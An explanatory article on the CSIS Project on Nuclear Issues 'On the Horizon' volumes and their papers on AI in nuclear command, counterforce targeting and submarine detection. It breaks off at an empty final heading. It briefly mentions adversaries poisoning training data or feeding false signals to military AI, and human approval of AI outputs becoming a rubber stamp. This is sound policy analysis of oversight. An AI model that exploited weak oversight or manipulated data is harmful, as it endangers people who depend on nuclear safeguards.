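# On the Horizon: the CSIS Project on Nuclear Issues essay series and its papers on AI and nuclear stability

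## What is On the Horizon, and how are its papers produced?

*On the Horizon* is a series of edited volumes about nuclear weapons policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, has published it since 2019 through its Project on Nuclear Issues (PONI). The authors are graduate students and people early in their careers, and most of them wrote their papers during the Nuclear Scholars Initiative, a six-month training programme that PONI runs. The papers cover subjects from naval reactors to Kazakhstan's diplomacy. A minority concern artificial intelligence or autonomy, meaning machines that carry out tasks without step-by-step human direction. The eighth volume, *On the Horizon* (2025), by Ahmed, Badu and colleagues, published in December 2025, has twenty papers, three of them mainly about AI.

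Those few papers bear on a decision that affects people who never think about nuclear policy. The United States is modernising its nuclear bombers, submarines and land-based missiles, along with the sensors, links and procedures a president would use to learn of an attack and order a response. Specialists call this network nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3. Public discussion of AI in NC3 tends to focus on whether a machine might launch the missiles. There is some agreement between governments on that point. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, as PONI's director, Heather Williams, recalled at CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025).

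Their statement does not cover most of the possible uses of AI in nuclear operations. CSIS's *Left of Launch*, an article on PONI's website, says AI is likely to be used well before any launch decision, in areas such as intelligence and warning, modelling, and maintenance. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons* (2025), in the Texas National Security Review, also sees possible gains in maintenance and operational planning, but warns that some of the risks are inherent in machine learning. A president could keep the final say and still base the decision on information that a program had filtered, ranked or flagged.

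### The programme and its reviewers

CSIS founded PONI in 2003 to develop a new generation of nuclear specialists in policy, technical work and military operations. Its two main programmes for young professionals are the Nuclear Scholars Initiative and a series of conferences. Applicants to the Initiative send a research proposal, a CV and a letter of recommendation. On its *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* page for the 2026 class, CSIS directs anyone with more than seven years' experience elsewhere. The scholars meet at CSIS once a month for six months. For the class of 2025, each meeting was a day-long workshop with senior officials and technical experts; the 2026 programme extended each meeting to two days. Scholars hear talks, debate in small groups, and take part in simulations and tabletop exercises. In March 2024, Christopher Ford, a former State Department official, spoke to the class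 about new technology, and later posted the text as *Emerging Technologies and the Nuclear Weapons Arena* (2024).

The classes mix people who study nuclear forces with people who work in them. The 25 members of CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative Class of 2025* included an Air Force captain who operates intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs), an engineer at the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, a member of NATO's nuclear policy staff, and researchers from the Federation of American Scientists and the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. The three who wrote mainly about AI had all worked on it before. Andrew Fishberg was a doctoral student in robotics and AI at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Ariel Phuphaphantakarn was writing a thesis on AI in nuclear affairs at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies. Philipp Rombach, a researcher at the Lawrence Livermore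 weapons laboratory, had surveyed an elite group for his master's thesis about how they expected AI to affect nuclear stability.

According to CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Class of 2022 Applications*, every scholar has to write something, which could be an article for the annual volume, a shorter analysis for PONI's website or a joint research project. Drafts go to the other scholars, then to members of the CSIS *Mid-Career Cadre*, a group of professionals with seven or more years in the field, and to senior experts. In the acknowledgments of Ahmed and colleagues, PONI thanks the experts and the cadre for reviewing and editing the chapters and for mentoring the authors.

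That double role is the main difference from peer review at an academic journal. A journal editor sends a manuscript to outside specialists, who often do not know who wrote it and can recommend that the journal reject it. PONI does its selecting when it admits the scholars. After that, the reviewers are colleagues and teachers whose job is to improve the paper. CSIS does not describe any anonymous refereeing. Volume 8 includes 20 of the 25 scholars of 2025, but a rejection rate cannot be worked out from this, since some of the other five may have chosen to write something shorter.

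None of this makes the papers bad. Fishberg thanks three further readers by name and discloses using ChatGPT to refine sentences. But the contents list of volume 8 shows signs of haste. It gives Fishberg's paper a different title from the one printed above the paper itself, and misspells "nuclear" in another paper's title. The papers are best read as arguments by well-placed beginners, and their footnotes are worth checking on anything that matters.

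CSIS takes no positions on policy and attributes all views in the volumes to their authors.

### The volumes

PONI collected its scholars' work before it adopted the title *On the Horizon*. CSIS's *Nuclear Scholars Initiative* (2015) contains papers by the class of 2014, and CSIS published a similar collection from 2016. The current series has eight volumes. CSIS lists them with their editors on PONI's website but omits volume 6, which it posted on the same site in May 2024. Each volume contains papers by one class of scholars, and the first three also include papers from PONI's conferences.

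| Volume | Date | Editors | Class | Papers | AI and related technology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | February 2019 | Sarah Minot Asrar, Rebecca Hersman | 2018 | 17 | Two: missile autonomy, submarine detection |
| 2 | April 2020 | Simone Williams, Rebecca Hersman | 2019 | – | AI among the topics CSIS advertised |
| 3 | February 2021 | Reja Younis | 2020 | 14 | No title names AI |
| 4 | May 2022 | Reja Younis | 2021 | 20 | Two on emerging technologies |
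| 5 | February 2023 | Reja Younis, Jess Link | 2022 | 13 | No title names AI |
| 6 | May 2024 | Doreen Horschig, Jess Link | 2023 | – | One of four parts is on technology |
| 7 | January 2025 | Doreen Horschig | 2024 | – | AI named in the introduction |
| 8 | December 2025 | Doreen Horschig | 2025 | 20 | Three mainly about AI |

CSIS's online descriptions of volumes 2, 6 and 7 do not list the papers. Volume 6 of CSIS's *On the Horizon* has a part called "The Nexus of Technology and Nuclear Weapons". The introduction to CSIS's *On the Horizon Vol. 7* lists AI, hypersonic weapons and cyber capabilities as technologies that are changing deterrence.

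Titles are only a rough guide to how many papers deal with AI, and counting by title probably misses some. Ari Kattan's paper in volume 1, for example, is about finding submarines, but the technologies it covers include computing power and the analysis of very large data sets. CSIS's own summaries can overstate the coverage of AI. CSIS describes *On the Horizon Vol. 3* as including papers on "the role of artificial intelligence and cyber resilience in nuclear security", but none of the 14 titles listed for that volume on PONI's website mentions AI. The same sentence appears in the description of *On the Horizon Vol. 2*, so somebody may well have copied it from one year to the next. The description of *On the Horizon, Vol. 8* is accurate. It lists AI in nuclear command first among the key topics, and the volume contains the three AI papers.

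It is unclear whether a ninth volume will follow. PONI had a class in 2026, but on that year's programme page CSIS offers scholars the chance to publish a short piece on its blog and does not mention a book chapter.

### Who paid for them

US government agencies supported the first seven volumes of *On the Horizon*. In the first, PONI thanks the Department of Defense, the Defense Threat Reduction Agency (DTRA) and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA). DTRA is the Pentagon's agency for countering weapons of mass destruction, and NNSA, part of the Department of Energy, looks after the country's nuclear warheads. CSIS credits NNSA with supporting volumes 2 to 5, and PONI's website also thanks DTRA and the Defense Department for volume 3. Both DTRA and NNSA helped fund volumes 6 and 7. For volume 8, CSIS names no agency and refers only to "general support to PONI".

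DTRA and NNSA have a stake in the American arsenal, but nothing in the volumes indicates that a funder chose a topic or a conclusion, and some papers argue against existing or proposed programmes. John Maslin, in volume 1, opposes building another site for missile interceptors. Ruby Russell, in volume 3, proposes giving the nuclear first-strike mission to non-nuclear weapons. If the funding has an influence, it more plausibly affects who applies and which questions seem worth six months of work. Two members of the 2025 class worked at DTRA and NNSA, and few titles in the series question nuclear deterrence itself. "General support" usually means money for an organisation as a whole, so the phrase does not link the AI papers in volume 8 to a particular sponsor or rule out government money.

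### Deterrence and nuclear command

Deterring an adversary means persuading it not to attack by threatening a response it would find unacceptable. A threat of nuclear retaliation works only if some of the defender's weapons would survive the attack. A state that could retaliate after a nuclear first strike has a second-strike capability, which usually relies on submarines hidden at sea.

Strategic stability is the condition in which no nuclear-armed state has a strong incentive to strike first in a crisis or to engage in an arms race in peacetime. It depends on beliefs as much as on hardware, because a government that thinks its missiles are about to be destroyed has a reason to fire them, even if that belief is wrong.

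Between the weapons and the people who decide on their use stands NC3. Fishberg, in Ahmed and colleagues, divides it into five functions:

- **Situation monitoring** is the work of the satellites, radars and analysts that detect a possible attack and assess it.
- **Planning** prepares the options from which a leader could choose.
- **Decisionmaking** is the choice itself, with the consultation around it.
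- **Force direction** carries the order to the crews, who must be able to confirm that it is genuine.
- **Force management** keeps weapons, people and equipment ready the rest of the time.

AI could be used at any of these points, and the danger varies considerably among them. A program that predicts when a pump will fail is part of force management, and people have time to catch its mistakes. They have only minutes to catch the mistakes of a program that helps decide whether a radar track is a missile.

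### The debate of January 2025

Before they began writing for the volume, the class of 2025 scholars attended a debate at CSIS on 24 January 2025, in an audience of just over a hundred. Two specialists debated whether the United States should rely more on AI "to enhance decision-making in its NC3 systems".

Sarah Mineiro, a consultant who used to work in the Pentagon, spoke in favour. Mineiro argued that AI is already in the system, since engineers use it to design chips and it helps process signals from missile-warning sensors. Mineiro said it could also improve war games and planning, and give the president more time to think. An ICBM leaves the president roughly 25 to 30 minutes, and more of that time remains if a machine can quickly classify the objects and work out their flight paths. Mineiro ruled out automated authority to release weapons and also opposed having AI draft the American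 response.

Paul Scharre, of the Center for a New American Security, another Washington research institute, thought that a human in the loop (a person who must decide before the system can act) offers less protection than it seems to. When the Patriot air defence system shot down two friendly aircraft in 2003, the people nominally in charge did not understand what the automation was doing. Scharre's central point was that an AI system performs badly in situations its training data did not cover, and there is no data on nuclear war. Such a system might therefore work well in peacetime, lead its operators to trust it, and then fail in the crisis they had bought it for. Adversaries could also feed it false signals or tamper with its training data.

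Both speakers accepted what practitioners call the "always/never" standard, which requires that the system always be able to carry out a president's order and never allow an accidental or unauthorised launch. Scharre thought AI could not meet it, since no AI is right every time. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University, who questioned both speakers, was less sure. Scharre had mentioned that the Air Force lost track of six nuclear missiles for 36 hours in 2007, and Andrews asked whether an automatic reminder would have helped. Scharre agreed that such simple checks are useful, but objected to systems too complex for their operators to understand. Self-driving cars had accidents while they improved on real roads, and nuclear command cannot learn that way.

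Mineiro and Scharre disagreed less than the motion suggested. Neither wanted a machine to release weapons, and neither objected to AI in chip design. They disagreed about using AI for warning and assessment, and neither made a complete case. Mineiro didn't say how many of the 25 to 30 minutes are now spent processing data, so the size of the gain is unknown, and Scharre doubted that leaders would trust the output enough to use the extra time well. But Scharre's suggestion that AI might be right 80 or 90 percent of the time was an illustration, not a measurement of any warning system. The argument from training data is also stronger for some tasks than for others, because missile tests provide plenty of data on how a rocket flies, but there is no comparable data on what a government means by launching five of them. AI models have become far more capable since January 2025, but that gap in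 the data has not narrowed.

The scholars asked about the same weaknesses. Christina Prah, of Oak Ridge National Laboratory, asked how anyone could verify that a system is objective when people choose its data and might skew it. Mineiro had no easy answer. Adam Reynolds, an Army officer at DTRA, asked whether explainable AI (methods that show why a model produced a given output) would change Scharre's mind. Scharre said it would be a game-changer but was a long way off.

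Another questioner asked who would be responsible for a failure. Mineiro replied that responsibility always lies with the person who makes the decision. Williams then asked whether one could always trace who was responsible if AI had contributed to the president's understanding of events and something went wrong, and Mineiro said no.

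## How did the volumes before 2025 connect AI and autonomy with escalation?

Mineiro and Scharre were arguing about AI in a country's own warning system. Two papers in the first volumes of *On the Horizon* discuss a different danger, that AI, or technology close to it, might help one country find another's hidden nuclear weapons. Specialists use the term "counterforce" for an attack on an adversary's nuclear forces rather than its cities.

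Such tracking could lead to escalation even if no machine is involved in launch decisions. Suppose a government believes its rival can locate most of its missiles. In a crisis, it has reasons to scatter them, to let local commanders fire without further orders, or to launch as soon as its radars show an attack. The rival sees missiles leaving their garrisons and can't tell whether this is a precaution or preparation to fire. If it thinks war is coming anyway, striking first might save some of its cities. The same thing could happen if the government is wrong about what its rival can track.

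### Finding mobile missiles

Loss (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, the Final Piece to the Counterforce Puzzle?*, asked whether image recognition could make a disarming strike succeed. Rafael Loss worked at the Livermore laboratory at the time, and the laboratory issued a version of the paper before CSIS published it in volume 2. He starts with the failed campaign against Iraq's mobile Scud missile launchers in the 1991 Gulf War. The American-led coalition made roughly 1,500 air strikes against the launchers, and aircrews reported destroying about eighty, but the official survey of the air war could not confirm any. Most of what they hit seems to have been decoys, tanker trucks and other objects that looked like launchers on the sensors.

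Sensors have improved greatly since then. The political scientists Keir Lieber and Daryl Press calculated in 2017 that 20 radar satellites could cover at least 90 percent of North Korea's roads, with as many as 50 passes a day, and that eight drones could keep about 97 percent under constant watch. Loss objects that their calculation covers only the sensors, and that a person or program still has to recognise the launchers in the images.

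He doubted that AI could do this reliably. Developers have many pictures of trucks to train it on but few confirmed pictures of launchers. If one vehicle in a thousand is a launcher, a program that labels everything a truck is 99.9 percent accurate but never finds a launcher. Adding artificial pictures of launchers makes the program start to mistake trucks for launchers. North Korea could also disguise its launchers, build decoys or tamper with the training data. No one could properly test the system in advance, because only its use in an actual attack would show whether it worked.

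Loss concluded that AI would improve counterforce only marginally, but that even this could be dangerous. North Korea might respond by giving commanders advance authority to launch, storing warheads with their missiles and keeping its forces on high alert. Each of these steps would make an accidental or unauthorised launch more likely. North Korea might also build more missiles. If the United States then expanded its own forces to keep up, China could fear for its relatively small arsenal, even if Washington insisted that North Korea was the only target.

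### How good is good enough?

A simple calculation, which comes from none of the papers, shows roughly how reliable a disarming strike would have to be. If the attacker destroys each of *n* launchers independently with probability *p*, then on average *n*(1 − *p*) survive, and the chance that none survives is *p*ⁿ.

| Chance of destroying each launcher | Average survivors out of 100 | Chance that none of 100 survives | Chance that none of 20 survives |
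|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 5 | 0.6% | 36% |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 82% |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 98% |

A 95 percent success rate against 100 nuclear launchers would almost certainly leave at least one to fire back, even though the same rate would be superb in a conventional air campaign. Small arsenals are much more exposed, which helps to explain why Loss chose North Korea. The 97 percent road coverage is only the first factor in *p*, because the attacker still has to recognise each launcher and hit it in time.

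The assumption that errors are independent is doubtful for image recognition, because a camouflage net that hides one launcher will probably hide the others. In the extreme case, the system has a 95 percent chance of recognising every launcher and a 5 percent chance of recognising none. The average number of survivors is still five, but the chance of a perfect strike rises from 0.6 percent to 95 percent, and in the remaining 5 percent of cases all 100 launchers survive. Correlated errors therefore make a strike look more attractive, even though failure would be far worse. The attacker would also be guessing at the 95 percent, having never tried the system on the real target.

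In the companion article *Will Artificial Intelligence Imperil Nuclear Deterrence?*, Loss and the computer scientist Joseph Johnson (2019) argued that AI would not undermine deterrence. Yet they allowed that a government might consider an imperfect strike good enough, especially if it was overconfident about its missile defences. Zachary Kallenborn (2019) built on that concession in his reply, *AI Risks to Nuclear Deterrence Are Real*. He argued that AI would work alongside spies, satellites and human analysts, who could check its output, and that drones could check suspected launchers. An attacker would need all the targets in view only once, for a short time. He added that neither side would know in a crisis whether such an opportunity existed, so a Russian official who saw American bombers disperse might mistake a defensive move for the start of an attack.

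Kallenborn has the stronger argument about image recognition, since no military would rely on it alone. But human checks take time, as he concedes, and a launcher that moves during them has to be found again. He makes a brief window conceivable but does not estimate how likely one is.

### The hunt for launchers since 2019

Some of the technical claims from 2019 have not held up. Loss and Johnson wrote that AI could not easily carry knowledge from one area to another, which today's general-purpose models do routinely. To illustrate the limits of computing, they also said that a supercomputer would need longer than the age of the universe to find a salesman's shortest route through 120 cities. That is true only if the computer tries every route. Mathematicians had solved much larger cases with more efficient methods decades earlier.

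Their other objections apply even to a more capable model, which would still lack pictures of a launcher that an adversary has never shown and still couldn't rehearse the attack. More recent writers nonetheless expect AI to make a large difference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that AI-based intelligence work could make warheads, missiles and submarines much easier to locate. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* argues that a disarming strike is nearly impossible now, but that a wide lead in AI could make one feasible.

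The best recent evidence on hunting mobile missiles comes from June 2025, when Israel attacked Iran's conventionally armed launchers and claimed to have destroyed 120 of them, a third of the pre-war force. Iran fired 150 missiles in its first two waves of retaliation but only tens in later waves. CSIS's *Is the Hunt Back On?*, an analysis on PONI's website, considers this a closer guide to nuclear targeting than the Scud hunt, because Israel had much more at stake and had prepared for years, partly by smuggling drones into Iran. The paper's explanation of the results does not involve AI. Israel's campaign blunted Iran's retaliation, but if the missiles had been nuclear, Iran would still have had more than enough launchers left to retaliate.

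The same analysis models an American strike on China. Even if China loads all its new missile silos over the next decade, it could expect no more than two or three of those missiles to survive. Its mobile force would do better if it was already on high alert, but in the 2030s a strike could still reduce it to at most 22 launchers, with fewer than 30 working warheads. Those warheads could devastate American cities, but advocates of better missile defence want to be able to stop an attack of that size. It is therefore easy to imagine the combination that worried Loss and Johnson, a partial strike backed by faith in interceptors. The practical obstacles are that the United States would have to hold back many weapons to deter Russia, and that its conventional cruise missiles can't reach silos deep inside China.

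China could protect its silo missiles by firing them before the American warheads arrived, a posture known as launch on warning or launch under attack. *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025), from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), identifies this kind of posture as a possible response to military uses of AI. A country that adopts it depends entirely on its sensors being right. According to the analysis on PONI's website, China has three early-warning satellites in orbit.

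### Submarines

Ari Kattan's abstract in volume 1 raises the same worry about missile submarines. Kattan considers what would follow if the United States or an adversary took the lead in detecting them, and what more vulnerable submarines would mean for allies who rely on American nuclear protection. As with missiles, the belief that a rival could track submarines might be enough to create the risk. Kattan recommends new forms of communication between governments because arms control is fading.

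Seven years later, the threat looks more remote. In *Seeing Through "Transparent Oceans"*, Eli Sanchez (2026) judges it highly unlikely that missile submarines will become vulnerable in the coming decades. In *Assessing the SSBN Detection Capabilities of Emerging Technologies*, an earlier summary of the work, Sanchez finds that quantum sensors and advanced acoustic sensors don't address what currently limits detection, and that lasers and satellites would need implausibly large technical advances. The most promising method is to use AI to pick out a submarine's sound in recordings from passive sonar, which only listens, but published results suggest gradual improvement. Sanchez could assess only unclassified work, and navies keep their best results secret.

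Stefanick (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Underwater drones and sensors can protect a submarine as well as hunt it, and geography and ocean physics favour protection over long periods. Fetter and Sankaran (2024), in *Emerging technologies and challenges to nuclear stability*, worry more that combined technologies could allow continuous tracking of submarines, mobile launchers and bombers. An article from City St George's, University of London, goes further and predicts that submarines will no longer move undetected.

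Sanchez's case is most convincing on the sensors themselves because Sanchez examines which physical obstacle each one would remove. It is less reassuring for countries with noisy submarines, which can have trouble hiding them even without advances in AI. According to the PONI analysis, China's current missile submarines are two orders of magnitude noisier than American and Russian ones, and in a crisis they would probably have to stay in protected waters from which their missiles can't reach most of the United States.

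### Faster decisions and faster wars

A government whose weapons are safe could still make a bad decision in a hurry. In volume 2, Sam Guthrie wrote about whether Indian decision-support tools, meaning software that gathers information or recommends actions, would reduce nuclear stability with Pakistan. Craig Neuman wrote about American and Chinese doctrines of accelerated war in the same volume. In volume 4, Beenish Pervaiz wrote about emerging technologies and nuclear risk in South Asia. CSIS's web pages for the two volumes don't include abstracts of these papers, but other authors have since written about the same problems.

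Sethi's *How Artificial Intelligence Impacts Deterrence Stability* (January 2026) describes four ways military AI could unsettle deterrence. AI could expose hidden forces, compromise nuclear command (by breaking encryption or fabricating a threat), leave less time to calm a crisis, and lead leaders to overestimate their own advantage. Sethi also worries about software that shapes a decision formally left to a human. If a program ranks a routine movement of Pakistani launchers as a likely attack, an Indian leader can make a careful decision based on a false premise.

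AI used outside the nuclear forces could also contribute to escalation. Khan (2026) focuses mainly on the conventional armed forces of India and Pakistan, where AI could speed up weapons, shorten the time for decisions and make it easier to deny responsibility for an attack. Fabricated material adds to the confusion. The Irregular Warfare Center reports that after Indian strikes on 10 May 2025, AI-generated audio of a Pakistani commander declaring a nuclear alert spread on social media, along with fake satellite pictures of wrecked airfields. The crisis ended without nuclear use. The episode is evidence that convincing fakes circulate during crises between nuclear powers, but it doesn't show that they influence governments' decisions.

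Mineiro's claim that AI would give a president more time looks weaker in this setting. SIPRI (2025), in a paper on AI and nuclear risk, notes that military AI can cut the time needed to detect a threat and coordinate a response. That helps a leader facing a missile already in flight, but if both armies use AI to move faster in the days before, the leader may lose the minutes it saved. Nobody outside government can say how close India is to this. When SIPRI (2026) surveyed AI in the nuclear postures of China, India and the United States, official statements were so unclear that it had to rely on technical, media and industry reports.

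In October 2025 CNAS (2025), Scharre's institute, published an argument that the preferred American way of fighting China, a rapid campaign to paralyse its forces and leaders, could persuade Beijing to use its nuclear weapons before it lost them. Beijing might begin with a demonstration explosion over open water, and it's unclear whether Washington would take that as a signal to stop or as a reason to strike China's remaining weapons. This scenario doesn't require AI, but AI would make it worse by speeding up the campaign, so changing the plan's targets or tempo might do more good than restricting the technology.

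### Running the missiles from a distance

In volume 1, Jennifer Buxe Rogers wrote about increasing autonomy in the operation and maintenance of the American land-based missile force. According to the abstract, the options range from minor additions to a single remote launch control centre for the whole fleet. Rogers expects safer working conditions, better crew morale and more missiles available at any time, but leaves cybersecurity and nuclear surety (the measures that keep weapons safe, secure and under authorised control) for separate study.

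That division of labour is reasonable for maintenance tools, but it leaves out the hardest problem with a single control centre. The Air Force now spreads control of its missiles over dozens of underground centres, with aircraft as a backup. Replacing those centres with one would give an attacker or a hacker a single target. That could strengthen the temptation to strike first, even if the missiles were as well protected as before.

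The Air Force has since moved some work away from the silos. MilitarySpot's *ICBM Launch Codes Changed Remotely* (2024) reported that in August 2024 crews changed the codes across the force by secure transmission from their launch control centres, so maintenance teams no longer had to visit every silo. People ordered and carried out the change, and the report mentions no AI. This was remote control rather than autonomy, which would hand over part of the task and need different safeguards.

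### When a new technology matters

In volume 4, Matt Gilbert considered when a new technology should worry people who care about nuclear stability. CSIS's online descriptions of the next three volumes identify no paper as mainly about AI. CNAS's *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025) gives one later answer to Gilbert's question, that the risk depends on the role people play, whether the AI system becomes a single point of failure, and whether AI favours attack or defence. Judged by whether they create a single point of failure, Rogers's maintenance tools look fairly harmless, but the single control centre does not. Sanchez and Kallenborn disagree about whether AI favours attack or defence.

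None of the three addresses the problem, raised by both Loss and Kattan, that governments may act on what they believe a technology can do. Horowitz (2026) does address it in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, arguing that the risks countries accept when they bring AI into the nuclear domain depend on their beliefs about its progress as well as the progress itself. Such beliefs are hard for a rival to correct. If the United States truthfully told North Korea that US software can't find every launcher, North Korea would have little reason to believe it.

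## Can AI be made trustworthy enough for nuclear command?

A government that wants to use AI in its nuclear command has to find out whether the software works before a crisis occurs. Andrew Fishberg considers how it could do so in "Is AI 'Worth the Squeeze' for NC3?", his paper in Ahmed and colleagues. He borrows much of his argument from the safety engineering of self-driving cars. He concludes that AI is worth using in NC3 only where engineers can show that it deserves trust, and that they can show this far better for some kinds of AI than for others.

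### What counts as AI

US law defines AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for goals people have set. Fishberg points out that a spreadsheet that fits a straight line to data meets that definition. So does the Cold War equipment that filtered sensor signals and alerted an operator when they crossed a threshold. Hays (2026) gives examples in *On the Precipice*, a study for the Federation of American Scientists. The SAGE air defence network, begun in the 1950s, used large computers to process radar data, and by the 1970s American satellites could automatically pick out the infrared signature of a missile plume.

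A rule about "AI in NC3" could therefore cover both a decades-old radar filter and a language model that drafts strike options. This ambiguity already confuses the debate. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general, wrote that there was no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into its NC3 systems. A few months earlier, experts at a workshop had agreed that AI was already in parts of NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025). Both accounts may be right, because the workshop counted older rule-based programs as "classic AI" and Shanahan seems to have had newer systems in mind.

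Fishberg's own definition equates AI with the universal approximation theorem, which holds that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired. This doesn't solve the problem, because polynomials can do the same over a bounded range, and an official can't use the theorem to tell whether a network has learned the right function from its data. Fishberg is more useful when he stops relying on the single term "AI" and sorts systems by what they do and what assurance each one allows.

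### Why testing runs out

Human drivers have roughly one death per million hours of driving. To show that its self-driving car is a thousand times safer, a company would have to demonstrate a rate of one death per billion hours. Fishberg estimates that this would take about a billion hours of testing, or more than 110,000 years of continuous driving. If the engineers change the software, they have to start the count again.

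A billion hours without a death would be weak evidence, because a car that exactly matched the target would have a 37 percent chance of achieving that. The company would need about three billion for 95 percent confidence. But a million cars already on the road could collect a billion hours in six weeks of nonstop driving.

There is no such fleet of nuclear warning systems. A single system that ran for sixty years without a serious false alarm would accumulate about 526,000 hours of operation. With 95 percent confidence, that record would show only that such alarms happen less than once every twenty years on average. The record would also include no real attack, so it would provide no evidence that the system could recognise one.

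Simulations can supply artificial attacks for training, but a program may learn the quirks of the simulator and then fail outside it. Calculating the expected risk doesn't help much either. An insurer multiplies the probability of an accident by the damage it would cause, but here the probability is tiny and unknown and the damage is almost unlimited, so the result depends entirely on the probability one guesses.

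### What a proof can cover

Formal verification is a mathematical proof that a model of a system always meets a stated requirement. Fishberg explains it by comparison with a bridge. Engineers don't certify a bridge by piling weight on it to see whether it collapses. They work in five steps:

1. They establish what the bridge has to withstand, such as lorries, storms and earthquakes.
2. They choose a mathematical model of the steel, the concrete and the ground.
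3. They turn the needs into exact requirements, for example that the bridge must carry one hundred 80,000-pound trucks spread evenly along it.
4. They prove that the design meets every requirement within the model, and leave a margin for uncertainty.
5. They build the bridge and keep inspecting it, because the proof holds only while the model's assumptions do.

Engineers can treat some AI systems in the same way. Suppose a simple detector takes two sensor readings, *a* and *b*, computes the score 2*a* − *b*, and sounds an alarm if the score is above 1. If the readings are 0.3 and 0.2, and each could be off by up to 0.1, the highest possible score is 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7, so no error within that range can set off the alarm. This calculation covers infinitely many inputs, which testing could never do. A real neural network chains together a vast number of such calculations, and the bounds tend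 to get looser at each layer. Fishberg accepts that certifying neural networks is a young field with many open questions.

Where it works, it also reduces the need to start again after every change. If a car needs a new laser sensor, engineers only have to check that the replacement meets the tolerances the proof assumed.

A formal proof that a system is safe applies to the real system only if the model and the requirements behind it are right. In November 1979 somebody loaded a training tape into a working American warning computer and caused a false alarm. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, Herbert Lin of Stanford University argues that an AI system combining all the warning data would almost certainly have taken the tape for a real attack, because a realistic tape contains the same data the sensors would report in one. Formal verification would not have prevented this, since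 a detector proven to sound the alarm whenever the data show an attack would still have sounded it. The mistake was to assume that the data came from the sensors, and engineers can check an assumption only if somebody has thought to write it down.

### Do language models rule out guarantees?

Fishberg thinks language models can't have assurances as strong as those for simpler systems, and he relies on the Kleinberg-Chouldechova impossibility theorem. The theorem applies to a program that looks for real threats in two groups of cases, when threats are more common in one group than in the other. Unless the program is perfect, its results for the two groups must differ in the share of real threats it catches, the share of harmless cases it wrongly flags, or the share of its alerts that are correct.

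Take a detector that catches 90 percent of real launches and wrongly flags 10 percent of harmless events. Out of 1,000 events, it would produce these alerts:

| Real launches among 1,000 events | Correct alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 450 | 50 | 90% |
| 100 | 90 | 90 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 on average | 99.9 on average | 0.9% |

To make 90 percent of the second row's alerts correct without missing more launches, engineers would have to cut its false alarms to about 1 percent of harmless events. The first two rows would then have different false alarm rates.

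The last row matters most for nuclear warning. Real attacks are so rare that even a good detector's alerts would nearly all be false. The same alert from the same detector would also deserve more weight in a crisis than in a quiet year.

But the theorem doesn't establish Fishberg's broader claim. It also applies to a simple missile detector, for which he thinks strong guarantees are possible. He accepts that engineers can keep the errors for every group below a safe limit even if they can't make them equal. The theorem also doesn't affect many things an analyst would want from an intelligence summary. For instance, an ordinary program could check that every number in the summary appears in one of the sources.

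The third step of the bridge method is the real obstacle. Nobody knows how to state mathematically that a summary is faithful, or that it leaves out only what doesn't matter, and without an exact requirement there is nothing to prove. So Fishberg is probably right about language models, though not for the reason he gives.

He also wrote that there were reasons to expect language models to plateau before reaching general intelligence, and he repeated the joke that they are "stochastic parrots". Progress in 2026 has made those remarks outdated. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) recounts that in July leading technologists warned they could be close to automating AI research. The case for verification doesn't depend on a plateau, because even if a model could find every proof unaided, somebody would still have to decide what it should prove.

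### Six levels of automation

Fishberg adapts a standard from the car industry that ranks vehicles from no automation to full automation. His version for NC3 has six levels.

| Level | What the system does | Assurance available | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0. Classical signal processing | Alerts a person when sensor readings cross a set threshold | Decades of use and an established safety culture | Familiar faults, including false alarms |
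| 1. Augmented signal processing | Uses machine learning to find complex patterns in sensor data | Formal verification | A wrong model or a missing requirement |
| 2. Information synthesis | Sifts and summarises reports for analysts | Explanations that people can audit | A distorted picture of events |
| 3. Strategy recommendations | Proposes and compares actions, using information an operator supplies | Explanations that refer to the data and to the system's values | Operators drawn towards particular plans |
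| 4. Human-in-the-loop automation | Gathers its own information and recommends an action | Human approval and auditing of the whole process | Approval that becomes a rubber stamp |
| 5. Full automation | Launches without a person | None that Fishberg considers sufficient | Unintended nuclear use, and less careful copies elsewhere |

A Level 5 system would resemble a modernised Soviet Dead Hand. Fishberg thinks the best protection is for nobody to build one, since even a state that trusted its own system would, by building it, encourage others to build worse ones.

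The most important boundary is between levels 1 and 2, where the work changes from measuring signals to interpreting reports. Fishberg defines level 1 partly by its strong formal guarantees, so some systems fit neither level. A neural network that detects launches in sensor data but is too complicated to verify isn't level 1 by his definition, and it isn't level 2 because it doesn't summarise anything. Even a verified network may have a narrower guarantee than officials expect. As in the toy example, the proof may show that small sensor errors won't change the answer without showing that the answer is right.

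By Lin's criteria in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, a higher level is not necessarily more dangerous, though the numbering also suggests that it is. Lin considers a use of AI safer when the stakes are low, similar commercial products exist, humans have time to review the output, there is a clear truth to check it against, work can continue without the AI, and there is some way to limit the damage if it fails. A level 3 program that helps staff prepare war plans over several months could therefore be safer than a level 2 program that summarises satellite reports while missiles are in the air.

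Hays classifies uses of AI by their possible consequences and rates both AI-assisted targeting and the automatic sorting of information in command centres as medium risk. Hays also includes the danger that software rerouting communications could accidentally cut off a key decision-maker, which is hard to place on Fishberg's scale. A level number is useful shorthand for what a program does, but officials would also need to know how long people have to check its work.

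### When approval becomes a formality

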